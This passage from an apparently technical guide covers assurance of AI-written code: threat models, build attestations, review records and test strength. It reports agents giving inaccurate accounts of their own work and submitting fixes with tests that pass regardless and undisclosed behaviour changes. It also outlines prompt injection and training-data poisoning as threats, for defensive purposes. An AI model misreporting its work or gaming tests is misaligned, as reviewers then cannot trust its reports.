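| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Every source of text that outsiders can write to, such as bug reports, comments, web pages and other people's code | Session logs that show what the agent read, and results of attack tests on the same agent with the same settings |
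| Invented package names that an attacker can register | Every outside package the agent added | A dependency list for the release, with a check that each package is the intended one and a named person who approved it |
| Altered agent configuration | Every file that gives the agent standing instructions or starts commands automatically, and who may edit it | A reviewed history of changes to those files, and a record of the versions in force during each session |
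| Poisoned training data | The models and versions that wrote or reviewed the code | Tests and reviews of the release by people or models unlikely to share the same flaw |
| The agent's own access | Every password, access token, command and network address available to it | The permission settings for each session, and a log of commands and connections |

Hidden instructions, which researchers call prompt injection, do the most damage when the agent has wide access. *GitInject* (2026) examines agents that run automatically inside a project's build system, where they can execute commands and hold a token that can change the repository, but must also read pull requests from strangers. The threat model assumes an adversary who can only submit content through public channels. The study excludes projects in which a maintainer must approve each run of the agent, but it adds that approving a run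 restores the exposure, so the requirement doesn't help if the maintainer approves without reading the submitted text.

An attacker's options also depend on permissions. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only work through a repository's public issues from those who can put malicious material directly into its code. A threat model that covers only outsiders leaves out the second group, which for a company includes its own staff and contractors.

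Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can register the invented names and wait for someone to install them. Security specialists call this slopsquatting, and OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) lists it among the risks of AI tools. A dependency list alone does not protect against this threat, because once an attacker registers a name, the package is real and the program builds normally. Someone has to check that it is the package the team meant to use.

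A vendor's documents can't establish whether someone poisoned a model's training data by planting material to make the model write flawed code. Buyers can't inspect the data, and an assurance from the AI provider is weak evidence about any particular release. Confining the agent doesn't help either, since the flaw would be in the code it was supposed to write. The remaining defenses are to examine the code and to record which model wrote each change, so that the team can find the affected parts if a problem with that model comes to light.

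A good threat model also includes the risks that remain despite the team's protections. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) proposes fixed controls around an agent and still rates the remaining risk of prompt injection as medium. A sophisticated injection could pass the automated checks, leaving only a human reviewer to catch it.

### Should the threat model be public?

A vendor can publish the whole threat model, publish a summary and show the details to auditors, or disclose nothing. If it discloses nothing, a buyer who receives a clean test report cannot tell which attackers the tests covered. Kohnfelder and Shostack add that a record of no security incidents is hardly evidence of safety, because attackers may not have looked yet.

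Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the usual objection that publishing a threat model gives attackers a roadmap. They argue that a threat model describes how a product protects itself, not how to break it. If publishing it would help an attacker, it has probably exposed a real weakness, which the company should fix rather than hide. They also doubt that secrecy stops determined attackers, citing Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz despite presumably heavy secrecy. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *CISA feedback* likewise states that attackers are "doing just fine without roadmaps".

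Mavaddat's *Should We Publish Threat Models?* argues that disclosing a threat model is harder than it seems. A threat model detailed enough to be useful also reveals which threats the company chose to address first, how the system behaves when something fails, and what trade-offs its designers accepted. Redaction tends to remove the most useful parts. Mavaddat also worries that honest readers may mistake a statement of what the designers intended for a guarantee about the software that runs. A safe component can also end up in an unsafe system.

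Neither side offers measurements. Kohnfelder and Shostack say they did no formal survey and leave research on costs and effects to future work. Their reply to the roadmap objection is strong for design-level facts such as trust boundaries and exclusions, which are hard to change and could be worked out by a capable attacker. It is weaker for a flaw the team has found but not yet fixed, or for the exact settings of one hospital's servers.

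AI has also made secrecy less valuable, because anyone can now run a model over public code to look for flaws. Adventures in Nodeland quotes Linus Torvalds, who said in May 2026 that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public and has kept only serious ones private until it has a fix, according to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's lead developer.

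The US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies from other countries asked software makers to "embrace radical transparency and accountability" (CISA, 2023). ZwillGen lists high-level threat models among the guidance's recommended disclosures. Industrial Cyber's *New US CISA Recommendations on Security by Design* predicted that companies would resist this openness as long as the public attacks every manufacturer that has a security problem.

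A public summary with further details for auditors seems the best choice for most commercial products, provided that the summary names the release and date and gives the adversaries, trust boundaries, assumptions and exclusions in full. It should also include threats that the company considers fully dealt with, since otherwise readers can't tell whether anyone thought of them. The company can disclose unfixed flaws, staff names and site-specific settings only to the auditor, with a note in the summary that they exist. Disclosing everything under a confidentiality agreement is of some use to customers, but Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that buyers can't use it to compare products before signing a contract. Open-source projects have less reason to withhold details, since anyone can already read their code and usually the agent's configuration.

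Users can learn practical things from models that projects have already published:

- A developer who reads the Node.js document learns to check packages before installing them, because the project will not treat a malicious one as its own flaw.
- The curl policy tells developers to set their own limits on stalled transfers. It also warns them that curl doesn't clean up the data they pass to it.
- SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to journalists, lists its actors, assumptions and assets, and counts both authorised users and adversaries as actors.
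- When Apple and Google published the risks of their Covid contact-tracing system, critics could argue about the actual design. Kohnfelder and Shostack recall that many earlier objections were to designs that people had imagined.

A threat model is more useful when its wording is concrete, including to AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. *Not a Security Issue* (2026) calls an exclusion list the threat model restated as concrete cases. A scanner can compare its findings with curl's sentence excluding stalled transfers and the reason given for it, but could do little with a general statement that such attacks are out of scope. According to *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, AI-written reports often invent conditions that the software was never meant to withstand. Reports that find vulnerabilities therefore need checking against the threat model, as do reports that find none.

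### Does it help to tell the model the requirements?

Once a team has listed what the software must withstand, it can give the same list to the agent. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether this improves the code.

*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) comes from Vanta, which sells compliance software. It concerns SOC 2, an audit standard for how service companies protect data. Vanta gave three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) four programming tasks, once with no mention of security and once with an added sentence saying that the data was sensitive and the code was subject to SOC 2. Each model answered each prompt once, producing 24 programs in total. These were scored against checklists of 12 to 15 yes-or-no items that Vanta had written beforehand.

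| Task | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database configuration | 77–88% | 100% |
| Upload of files with personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Tool for storing files in Amazon's cloud | 47–50% | 87–100% |

With the sentence, every program reached 86% to 100%. Vanta reports a gain of 23 to 50 points, but that range leaves out the login service, which gained 0 to 7 points depending on the model, and Opus 5's database configuration, which gained 12. The models stored passwords safely even without the sentence, since that is how programmers normally write a login. Even with it, they did not add a second login step or a way to close old accounts, so a team has to ask for such features specifically.

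Vanta concludes that the choice of model mattered least. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 never differed by more than one item on a list, but Opus 5 did better on some tasks, with a sizable lead of 25 points on uploads without the sentence. All three models came from Anthropic, so a buyer can't infer from the result whether another company's model would do better or worse.

The experiment also shows how much a clean result depends on which flaws the search covers. Vanta first searched the 16 programs by Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 for four kinds of dangerous code and found none. After reading the programs, it added five more kinds, searched the same files again and found serious flaws in two of the upload programs. Both let anyone download documents without logging in. One also exposed a debugging tool that let a stranger run commands on the server, and the other listed every stored name and email address.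 Neither model made these mistakes when the request included the SOC 2 sentence.

With one program per combination, differences of an item or two may be due to chance, but the large gains on uploads and cloud storage are harder to explain that way. Some scores may be too high, because Vanta read the code without running it and people rechecked the automatic scorer's fails more thoroughly than its passes. The cloud-storage score is low partly because it doesn't count protections that Amazon applies by default. Counting two of these would raise Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from 47% to 60%. Vanta chose the items itself, and says that scoring 100% would not be enough for a program to pass an audit.

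Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested a setup in which the agent or a helper queried a database of security requirements and received those that matched the task. Each requirement had a version and a fixed identifier. Farinha calls these requirements "governed" because an organisation can trace and update them.

On DualGauge, a benchmark of short programs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 59 Python programs with the requirements and 59 without. The share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% without the requirements to 78.0% with them (95% confidence interval for the gain, 19 to 48 points), but the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The main measure, which Farinha had chosen in advance, was the number of programs that passed every test of both kinds. It rose from 12 to 18, which could be chance (p = 0.109).

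BaxBench tests a model by having it write 28 complete web applications and running real attacks against them. With Claude Opus 4.5 writing the code, the share of working applications that resisted every attack rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21). Only one more application was both working and secure, and most of the rise came from the drop in working applications from 26 to 21.

Flaws in the tests caused some of those failures. Of the six applications that worked without the requirements and failed with them, four failed because they were stricter than the tests allowed for. One accepted only passwords of at least eight characters, but the test logged in with "pass1". The other two contained ordinary programming errors. When Farinha reran a related experiment with more realistic test values, the requirements led by 20 applications to 17 with one web framework and tied at 19 with another.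 He designed that comparison after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence.

Farinha also wrote the security manual behind the database and built the software that delivers it, and outside experts have not reviewed its content. Each experiment used one model to write the code, with one attempt per task. In the DualGauge experiment, Farinha adjusted the instructions during trial runs that included 33 of the final 59 tasks, which may have tuned them to those tasks. A language model judged most of the security tests in that experiment, and in two cases it marked them all as passed even though the code hadn't run.

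Both experiments support giving an agent specific written requirements, which takes little effort, but they don't support treating the instruction as evidence that the agent followed it. In one BaxBench scenario, none of the 41 requirements that the database returned dealt with searches that an attacker can make extremely slow, and the application failed the test for that weakness. Of the 28 BaxBench programs written with the requirements, 27 cited their identifiers in the source, which made the code look thorough. A reviewer can use such a citation to look for a protection, but Farinha's search of the files could only establish that protections were present, not that they worked.

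## Recording how the code was made and reviewed

Suppose the clinic's supplier wants to stop the upload library leaving partial files on the disk when a client disconnects. A developer asks a coding agent for the fix, and two days later a new release is running at the clinic. If the disk fills up anyway six months later, an investigator will want to know which model wrote the cleanup code, what instructions it had, who read the result, and whether the program on the server was built from that code.

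### From prompt to release

Each step on the way to the release can leave a record that answers part of this.

| Step | Record | What an outsider can check with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer writes the request and the agent works on it | Session transcript, with the model version, the standing instructions in force and the output of every command | What the developer asked for, what the agent read, and which tests it ran |
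| The agent saves its changes | A commit with an ID, an author, a date and a label naming the AI tool | Which lines changed, and whether an AI tool had a hand in them |
| The agent adds an outside package | An updated dependency list | The name and version of every package in the release |
| A colleague reviews the pull request | Comments, questions, answers and a decision | Who looked at the change, and at which parts |
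| The server runs the tests | A log tied to the commit's ID | Whether the tests passed on exactly this code |
| The build platform produces the release | A signed build attestation | Which commit the release came from, and which platform built it |
| The operator deploys the release | A deployment log | Whether the running program is the file that the attestation describes |

The investigator works up the table from the bottom, going from the running program to the build attestation, then to the commit, and then to the pull request and its review. The link from the commit to the agent's session is easy to lose. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote in full, but some of the session transcripts were missing because the tool deletes them after 30 days by default. A team can preserve the link by copying each transcript, without any passwords or patient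 data, to its own storage and putting the session's ID in the commit message.

A commit label is usually a line at the end of the commit message, such as "Generated with Claude Code" or one listing the tool as a co-author. It may omit the model version, and it doesn't include the instructions given to the tool. Instruction files kept in the repository have their own version history, so the investigator can look up the text that applied when the code was written. The developer's private settings are not in the repository, so only the transcript can preserve them.

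When someone reports a flaw in a package, the team can use the dependency list, or software bill of materials, to find every release that contains it. As the previous section explained, the list doesn't show whether the package is the one the team meant to use.

### What a signed build record proves

The main standard for build records is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It usually works with in-toto, a framework that defines a common format for attestations. An in-toto attestation identifies a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. It also contains a statement and the statement's type, and whoever produces the attestation signs all of it. For a build, the statement covers the source commit, the platform and the build instructions.

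Before deploying the upload fix, the operator's software can check that the signature belongs to a build platform the operator trusts, that the hash matches the file about to go onto the server, and that the commit is the one the team reviewed. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, a company whose software measures test coverage. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the product. A build record would have shown that the file hadn't come from the expected repository in the expected way.

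SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, the current version of the standard, in November 2025. It has a Build track with three levels and a new Source track with four. At Build Level 1 a record exists, at Level 2 a hosted platform signs it, and at Level 3 the platform also isolates builds from one another and prevents them from accessing the signing secret. The Source track covers how people write, review and manage the code. According to SLSA's *Source*, Level 4 of this track requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch. An AI reviewer can't be one of the two. Meeting this requirement doesn't show how carefully either person read the change.

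Version 1.2.0 of the in-toto attestation format added a statement type for the results of checks and another for dependency lists in the SPDX 3 format, according to the release notes in GitLab's *Go*, an automated update notice. A team choosing a version may be confused because in-toto's *Specifications* still lists 1.0 as the stable one.

A valid signature is weaker evidence if an attacker can obtain the signing secret. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 84 package files from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers took a token from the memory of the project's build machine and used it to sign attestations indistinguishable from real ones. Several reports said the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but that the build platform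 had never met Level 3's isolation requirements. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the distinction is still useful to buyers, who can ask who assessed the build platform as well as whether the signature is valid.

A sound attestation proves only a program's origin and integrity. SLSA states that it doesn't cover whether the developers followed secure coding practices, whether the producer is honest, or whether the dependencies meet the same SLSA level. A copy of multer 2.1.0 with a sound attestation would still have let visitors fill the disk. But without the attestation, the clinic couldn't be sure that test results for the source code applied to the program on its server.

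### How much AI-written code carries a label?

Commit labels are much less reliable than build attestations, because nothing forces anyone to add or keep them. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents: commits by an agent's own account, telltale text in commit messages, tool names that developers had added to their author names, and configuration files that a particular agent reads.

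Most earlier studies of adoption relied on the first method, the account search. For Claude Code, it found 28,154 commits in the October 2025 data. Also searching the text of commit messages brought the total to 850,157, so the account search alone had found 3.3% of them. GitHub Copilot was even harder to detect. Its configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 data, but Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

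Many labels disappear when a maintainer squashes a pull request, combining all its commits into one, before merging it. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with the label of OpenAI's Codex, although Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset they used for comparison. Their commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories where Codex had opened pull requests.

To find out how often a match was wrong, they drew samples for each method and checked 495 matches by hand.

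| Trace | Correct matches, October 2025 data | Correct matches, April 2026 data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own account | 100% (92 of 92) | 100% (92 of 92) |
| Text in the commit message | 75% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
| Tool name added to the author's name | 79% of 38 | 87% of 38 |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92% of 50 |

The samples are small, and the 75% could be anywhere from 65% to 83%. Some of the patterns also picked up people whose name is Claude. Checking by hand exposed a much larger error in the other direction as well. The first search pattern for Replit, another coding agent, matched four commits in the October data, and the corrected one matched 312,705. Samples of matches can't reveal how many AI-written commits the search never found, and nobody knows that number. (The census also compares bugs and reverts in AI and human commits, which a later section covers.)

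A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the code. A buyer who needs to know should ask for session transcripts or the AI provider's usage logs. Khosravani and Mockus want a standard label for AI work, like the "Signed-off-by" line that many projects already require. Torvalds's objection that careless contributors won't label honestly would still apply. But a standard would help inside a company, where the build server can reject unlabelled commits from agents and copy the labels when it squashes a pull request.

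### Is the agent's account of its own work accurate?

Agents also describe what they did, but their descriptions may not be accurate. Leith checked the accuracy of such statements over the whole history of one project, a tool that recovers message formats from compiled Apple programs. Claude Sonnet models wrote all the code and tests over several weeks, in response to 678 user instructions.

Leith used an AI model to split the agent's replies into single statements, and scored about 3,900 of those readers were most likely to notice, such as conclusions and summary tables. Two models from competing companies independently compared each statement with the code, the transcripts and later events. A person rechecked 400 verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of statement.

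Claude scored simple facts, such as how many tests had passed, as right 94.3% of the time, explanations of how existing code worked 91.1%, and diagnoses of the cause of a problem 89.3%. Proposed fixes scored 79.4% when every proposal the user turned down counted as a failure, and 93.4% when those were excluded. Leaving proposals aside, between a fifth and a quarter of the replies contained at least one error.

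Some of the errors would be hard to notice without the transcript. The agent once wrote that four functions were "called millions of times", although it had measured the counts 33 seconds earlier and the highest was 296,681. Another time the user couldn't find a file, and the agent said it was in a separate part of the system. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had silently failed.

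Leith also looked for mistakes that the agent corrected before saving a commit, which don't appear in the commit history. On 15 (14.3%) of 105 occasions when the agent wrote code and ran tests, the tests caught a real error. Eight of these errors were in the tests themselves, four were in the program, and three came from older tests that the agent had forgotten to update. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 22%. This figure leaves out any errors that the tests missed, and the same model had written the tests.

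This was one project with one user, and another model or a less attentive user might produce quite different numbers. Still, one wrong factual statement in 18 is too many for an assurance case. If the agent reports that all 1,174 tests passed, the evidence is the server's log for that commit, and the pull request should link to it. Explanations and diagnoses are harder to check automatically, so reviewers should spend more of their time on them.

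### What should a review record hold?

On most platforms the default record of a review is a name, a date and the word "approved". For the upload fix, a more useful one would contain:

- **Who reviewed it.** A developer who knows the upload code and did not write the request to the agent.
- **How long it took.** Forty minutes for 62 changed lines. A long time proves little, since the reviewer may have been at lunch, but a very short one can rule out a careful reading.
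- **What the reviewer checked, and what they left out.** She read the changed lines and the two functions that call them, then cut the connection at five points during an upload. She did not test a disk that was already full.
- **What the reviewer asked.** Why does the cleanup wait until the file has closed? The submitter answered in his own words, and the answer is in the record.

With this record, the investigator can see that nobody tested a full disk. A bare approval wouldn't show whether anyone had, or whether the reviewer had done more than glance at the title. Such cursory approvals may not be rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source repositories where, excluding the highest-volume accounts, people reviewed more than three quarters of merged pull requests but commented on specific lines in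 only 20% to 26%. So about seven in ten reviewed changes received no comments on specific lines. Some of those reviewers may have found nothing wrong or written a general comment, which the study didn't count.

Whether maintainers merge a pull request is also weak evidence of its quality. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers 8,106 bug-fix pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers merged 65.0% of them and closed 26.1% without merging, and the other 8.9% were still open. Two of the researchers read 326 of the pull requests closed without merging to find out why.

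| Reason for closing | Share of the 326 |
| --- | --- |
| Another pull request had already fixed the problem | 22.1% |
| Tests failed | 18.1% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 15.3% |
| Nobody had worked on it for too long | 9.2% |
| The problem was minor or no longer existed | 8.0% |
| Reviewers started but never finished | 5.5% |
| Maintainers rejected the fix after revisions | 4.9% |
| Nobody reviewed it | 4.6% |
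| No explanation | 4.0% |
| Deployment failed | 3.1% |
| Other | 3.1% |
| The build failed | 2.1% |

Only about 39% of these closures were due to a faulty fix or a failed test, build or deployment. Another 10% never got a complete review. The merge rate a vendor quotes for its agent therefore partly reflects how busy the maintainers were. Merge rates ranged from 42.4% for GitHub Copilot to 81.6% for OpenAI Codex, whose fixes maintainers also tended to merge faster. As with AI World's rejection rates, these differences could reflect better fixes or laxer checks. The data come from 2025, so newer agents may do better. In METR's study, maintainers who had to read each patch and give reasons rejected about half of those that had passed the tests.

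### Are people reviewing less?

Chen and Stratton found that companies spent longer on review after they adopted agents. Bodkin and colleagues, however, found signs of thinner review in 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI tools.

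The table leaves out 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter. The last two rows come from dividing the study's totals by the number of reviewed pull requests.

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| The same, weighted by contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
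| Comments per 1,000 changed lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Changed lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

In the first row, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a typical monthly gap of 8.1 percentage points over the whole period. That row counts every pull request equally, so a few busy repositories can dominate it. The second row gives more weight to repositories with more active contributors, and the gap disappears. The gap in the first row probably comes from projects where a few people merge a lot of AI-assisted code. In projects with many contributors, people seem about as likely to review AI-assisted changes as other changes.

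Review comments per line fell by more than half, both in pull requests where the researchers detected AI use and in those where they didn't. Most of the drop happened because pull requests grew. Reviewers now write about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request, but each has between 65% and 110% more lines. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the extra lines may be easy to review, since the count includes generated files. Some of the changes with no detected AI use must also be AI-written, given how often labels are missing. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling comment rate as a reason to investigate, not as proof that people have stopped understanding the code.

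People reviewed about half of the merged pull requests from the 42 high-volume accounts in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the June figure was still 44%, which means much of the drop came from repositories that joined the count later. The study selected these accounts by volume alone and didn't establish how much of their code came from AI.

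### Asking people to explain the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether anyone understands the code. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and then call in the people responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use an AI tool to find and display files, but not to produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one person in the room has to know the answer.

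The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the organisation must pause every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. The results should not count against individuals in performance reviews, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

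An invented example in the paper shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best result for other teams to use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, colleagues reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. The team's leader describes the design well and says that the system excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague opens it and finds that the system instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. The system could therefore have promoted an unfinished run, and nobody in the room knows whether it ever has.

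Auditors can't examine everything, so they sample. The chance that random audits find at least one failure follows the same formula as pass@k. If 25% of an organisation's work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90. A modest programme can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it will probably miss a single function that nobody can explain in an otherwise well-run team.

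Nobody has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues designed them for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and leave adapting them to ordinary software to later research. Qualified auditors are scarce, and those who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail it. A small supplier could still apply the central idea with little effort. Once a month, someone from another team could pick a merged change at random and spend half an hour asking its submitter and reviewer how it works. The notes would be better evidence for an assurance case than a hundred approvals, provided that the supplier also keeps those from sessions that went badly.

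### What can AI reviewers add?

Many teams now have a second model review what the first one wrote. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on merged pull requests in which human reviewers had raised real problems. Eight models each reviewed 100 of these, and another model judged whether their comments matched the human ones. Given only the changed lines and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the problems people had raised. Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of their comments were false or about code that wasn't there.

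Adding the surrounding code and the outlines of the tests lowered every model's overall score. But the prompts never exceeded about 2,500 tokens (a few pages of text), while a current agent can open any file in the repository and run the program. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also well behind today's best. Current AI reviewers should therefore do considerably better, but Kumar's percentages can't be used to estimate how much better.

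The test also has no human baseline. A second person reading the same change would not raise all the same problems as the first. Some of the models' comments were correct but didn't count as finds because the human reviewers hadn't made them.

A team can run a similar test on its own history. The team takes 50 old pull requests in which a reviewer caught a real defect, gives the AI reviewer the code as it stood before the correction, and counts how many of the defects it finds. The result applies to one model version with one set of instructions, so the review record should name both. The record should also show what the team did about each warning. A review is weaker evidence if the same model wrote the code.

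### Signs that review has become a formality

Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Few teams will say this about themselves in a document for a buyer, but their records may show it:

- Approvals arrive faster than anyone can read. A person who approves a 772-line change after two minutes would have had to read more than six lines a second.
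- Pull requests keep growing while the number of comments on each stays flat or falls.
- The person who gave the agent its instructions also approves the result, or the only reviewer is the model that wrote it.
- Nobody has sent a change back in months, even though the release has needed several urgent repairs.
- People close the AI reviewer's warnings without a reply or an edit.
- Comments are about names and formatting, never about what happens when something fails.
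- The submitter answers a reviewer's question by pasting in the agent's explanation, and the discussion ends there.
- The team can describe the design fluently, but the second question about any part of it gets the answer "I would have to check".

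## Testing AI-written code

If all 400 tests of the clinic's upload library pass, the team knows that this version gave the expected results on those 400 inputs, on the machine that ran them. Whether that supports a wider claim depends on how well the inputs represent real use and whether the expected results are right. The expected results were often wrong even in the benchmark tests discussed in an earlier section. Testers call the source of the expected results the oracle. A coding agent can write hundreds of tests in a few minutes, but it may take the expected results from the code it has just written.

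### How strong are the tests?

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, reveals code that no test touches, but a line counts as covered even if no test would notice a mistake in it. The mutation score measures whether the tests notice mistakes. A tool plants one small fault at a time in the program, such as changing `>` to `>=`, and reruns the tests. Some faults make no difference to what the program does, so they don't count:

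mutation score = faults caught / (faults planted − faults that change nothing)

Suppose the upload library uses this function to decide whether to accept a file, with all sizes in whole megabytes:

```
def accept(size, free):
    if size > 50:
        return False
    if free - size < 1000:
        return False
    return True
```

The agent has written three tests, which check that the function accepts a 10 MB file when 50,000 MB are free, rejects an 80 MB file with the same free space, and rejects a 10 MB file when only 500 MB are free. Together they run every line, so coverage is 100%. The tool then plants nine faults.

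| Planted fault | Do the tests catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| The first `return False` becomes `return True` | Yes |
| The second `return False` becomes `return True` | Yes |
| The last line becomes `return False` | Yes |
| `size > 50` becomes `size >= 50` | No |
| `size > 50` becomes `size > 60` | No |
| `free - size` becomes `free + size` | No |
| `< 1000` becomes `<= 1000` | No |
| `< 1000` becomes `< 5000` | No |
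| `size > 50` becomes `size >= 51` | It changes nothing |

The mutation score is 3 / (9 − 1) = 37.5%. Four more tests would raise it to 100%: two with plenty of free space and files of 50 and 51 MB, and two with a 10 MB file and 1,010 and 1,005 MB free.

Mutation testing is slow. If a suite takes ten minutes, running it against 1,000 faults takes about a week on one machine, so many teams only plant faults in the lines that a pull request changes. Someone also has to work out which of the surviving faults don't affect the program's behaviour. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues built test suites for 224 programming problems and inspected the surviving faults by hand. Their suites averaged 96.7% line coverage and a mutation score of 86.1%. The mutation score was below 100% partly because some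 of the surviving faults had no visible effect.

Even a perfect score doesn't mean the expected results are right. If the clinic had asked for a limit of 20 MB and the agent wrote 50, tests based on the code could catch all eight faults and still pass with the wrong limit. The tool also can't plant a fault in code the agent left out, such as the missing cleanup after a dropped connection.

### Tests that pass with or without the fix

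When an agent submits a fix with a new test, a reviewer can run that test on the old code. If the test passes there too, it is no evidence that the fix works.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 30 agent-written fixes that were meant to make software faster and had already been merged by maintainers. They built each program as it was before and after the fix, and measured the same operation 12 times per version at each of three workload sizes. They counted a fix as successful if, at the largest size, it cut the operation's running time by at least 5%, by more than chance would explain, and achieved any speed-up claimed in its pull request. Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded and three gave a smaller improvement than claimed. The other nine either gave no significant improvement or made the operation slower.

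The agents' tests could run on the old code for 28 of the 30 fixes, and they passed for 17 of those. Such tests are reasonable for checking that a faster program gives the same answers as before, but they can't show that anything became faster. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because of its performance. One test by GitHub Copilot allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the old code finished in 41 microseconds, so it would fail only if the program became more than 2,000 times slower.

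Fourteen of the fixes also changed the program's behavior on untested inputs, and their descriptions omitted this change. After one fix, a search could miss an entry if the entries had been added in descending order. Another fix changed which permissions a user inherits. In a booking service, that could matter far more than speed.

Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to rebuild and measure. Such fixes tend to be small, and small gains disappear easily, so agents' performance fixes in general may fail to deliver the intended gains less often than these did. The fixes they studied date from October 2025 or earlier.

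### When one model writes both

Suppose the clinic wants the library to delete letters after 30 working days, and the model takes this to mean 30 calendar days. It writes code that deletes letters too early and a test that checks for deletion after 30 calendar days. The test passes, and more tests by the same model would probably pass too.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much this matters. Five models wrote solutions to short Python tasks, and the researchers kept those with faults that were fairly hard to detect. The models then wrote tests. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

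Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same session, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a new session from the task description alone. Models given both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models given the code alone, so they seem to have relied on the code once they could see it. Asking a model to check its own tests didn't close the gap between same-session and new-session tests, although it made Claude Haiku 4.5 write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374. Line coverage was mostly above 95% whichever way the models worked, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference in fault detection.

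Most of these models were small, and stronger ones may well detect more faults. Separating the tests from the code nearly doubled detection, but the tests still missed three quarters of the faults. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that only about 3% of the tests that models generated from buggy code exposed the bug.

Showing the model the code is nevertheless common. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveyed 20 methods for generating expected results, and 60% put the tested function's code in the prompt. Developers of test-generation tools usually judge the tests by whether they pass and cover the changed lines. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that this rewards tests that confirm a fault, because those tests also pass and cover the changed lines.

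A model can also write a test's expected results from the requirements, without seeing the program. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with five models on ten real bugs. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's behaviour, but accuracy varied a lot between bugs and between models. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a written specification helps models detect more faults, but that a person still needs to check the expected results.

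### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

Having a second author write the tests helps only if the two authors make different mistakes. Engineers once relied on the same idea for critical systems through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

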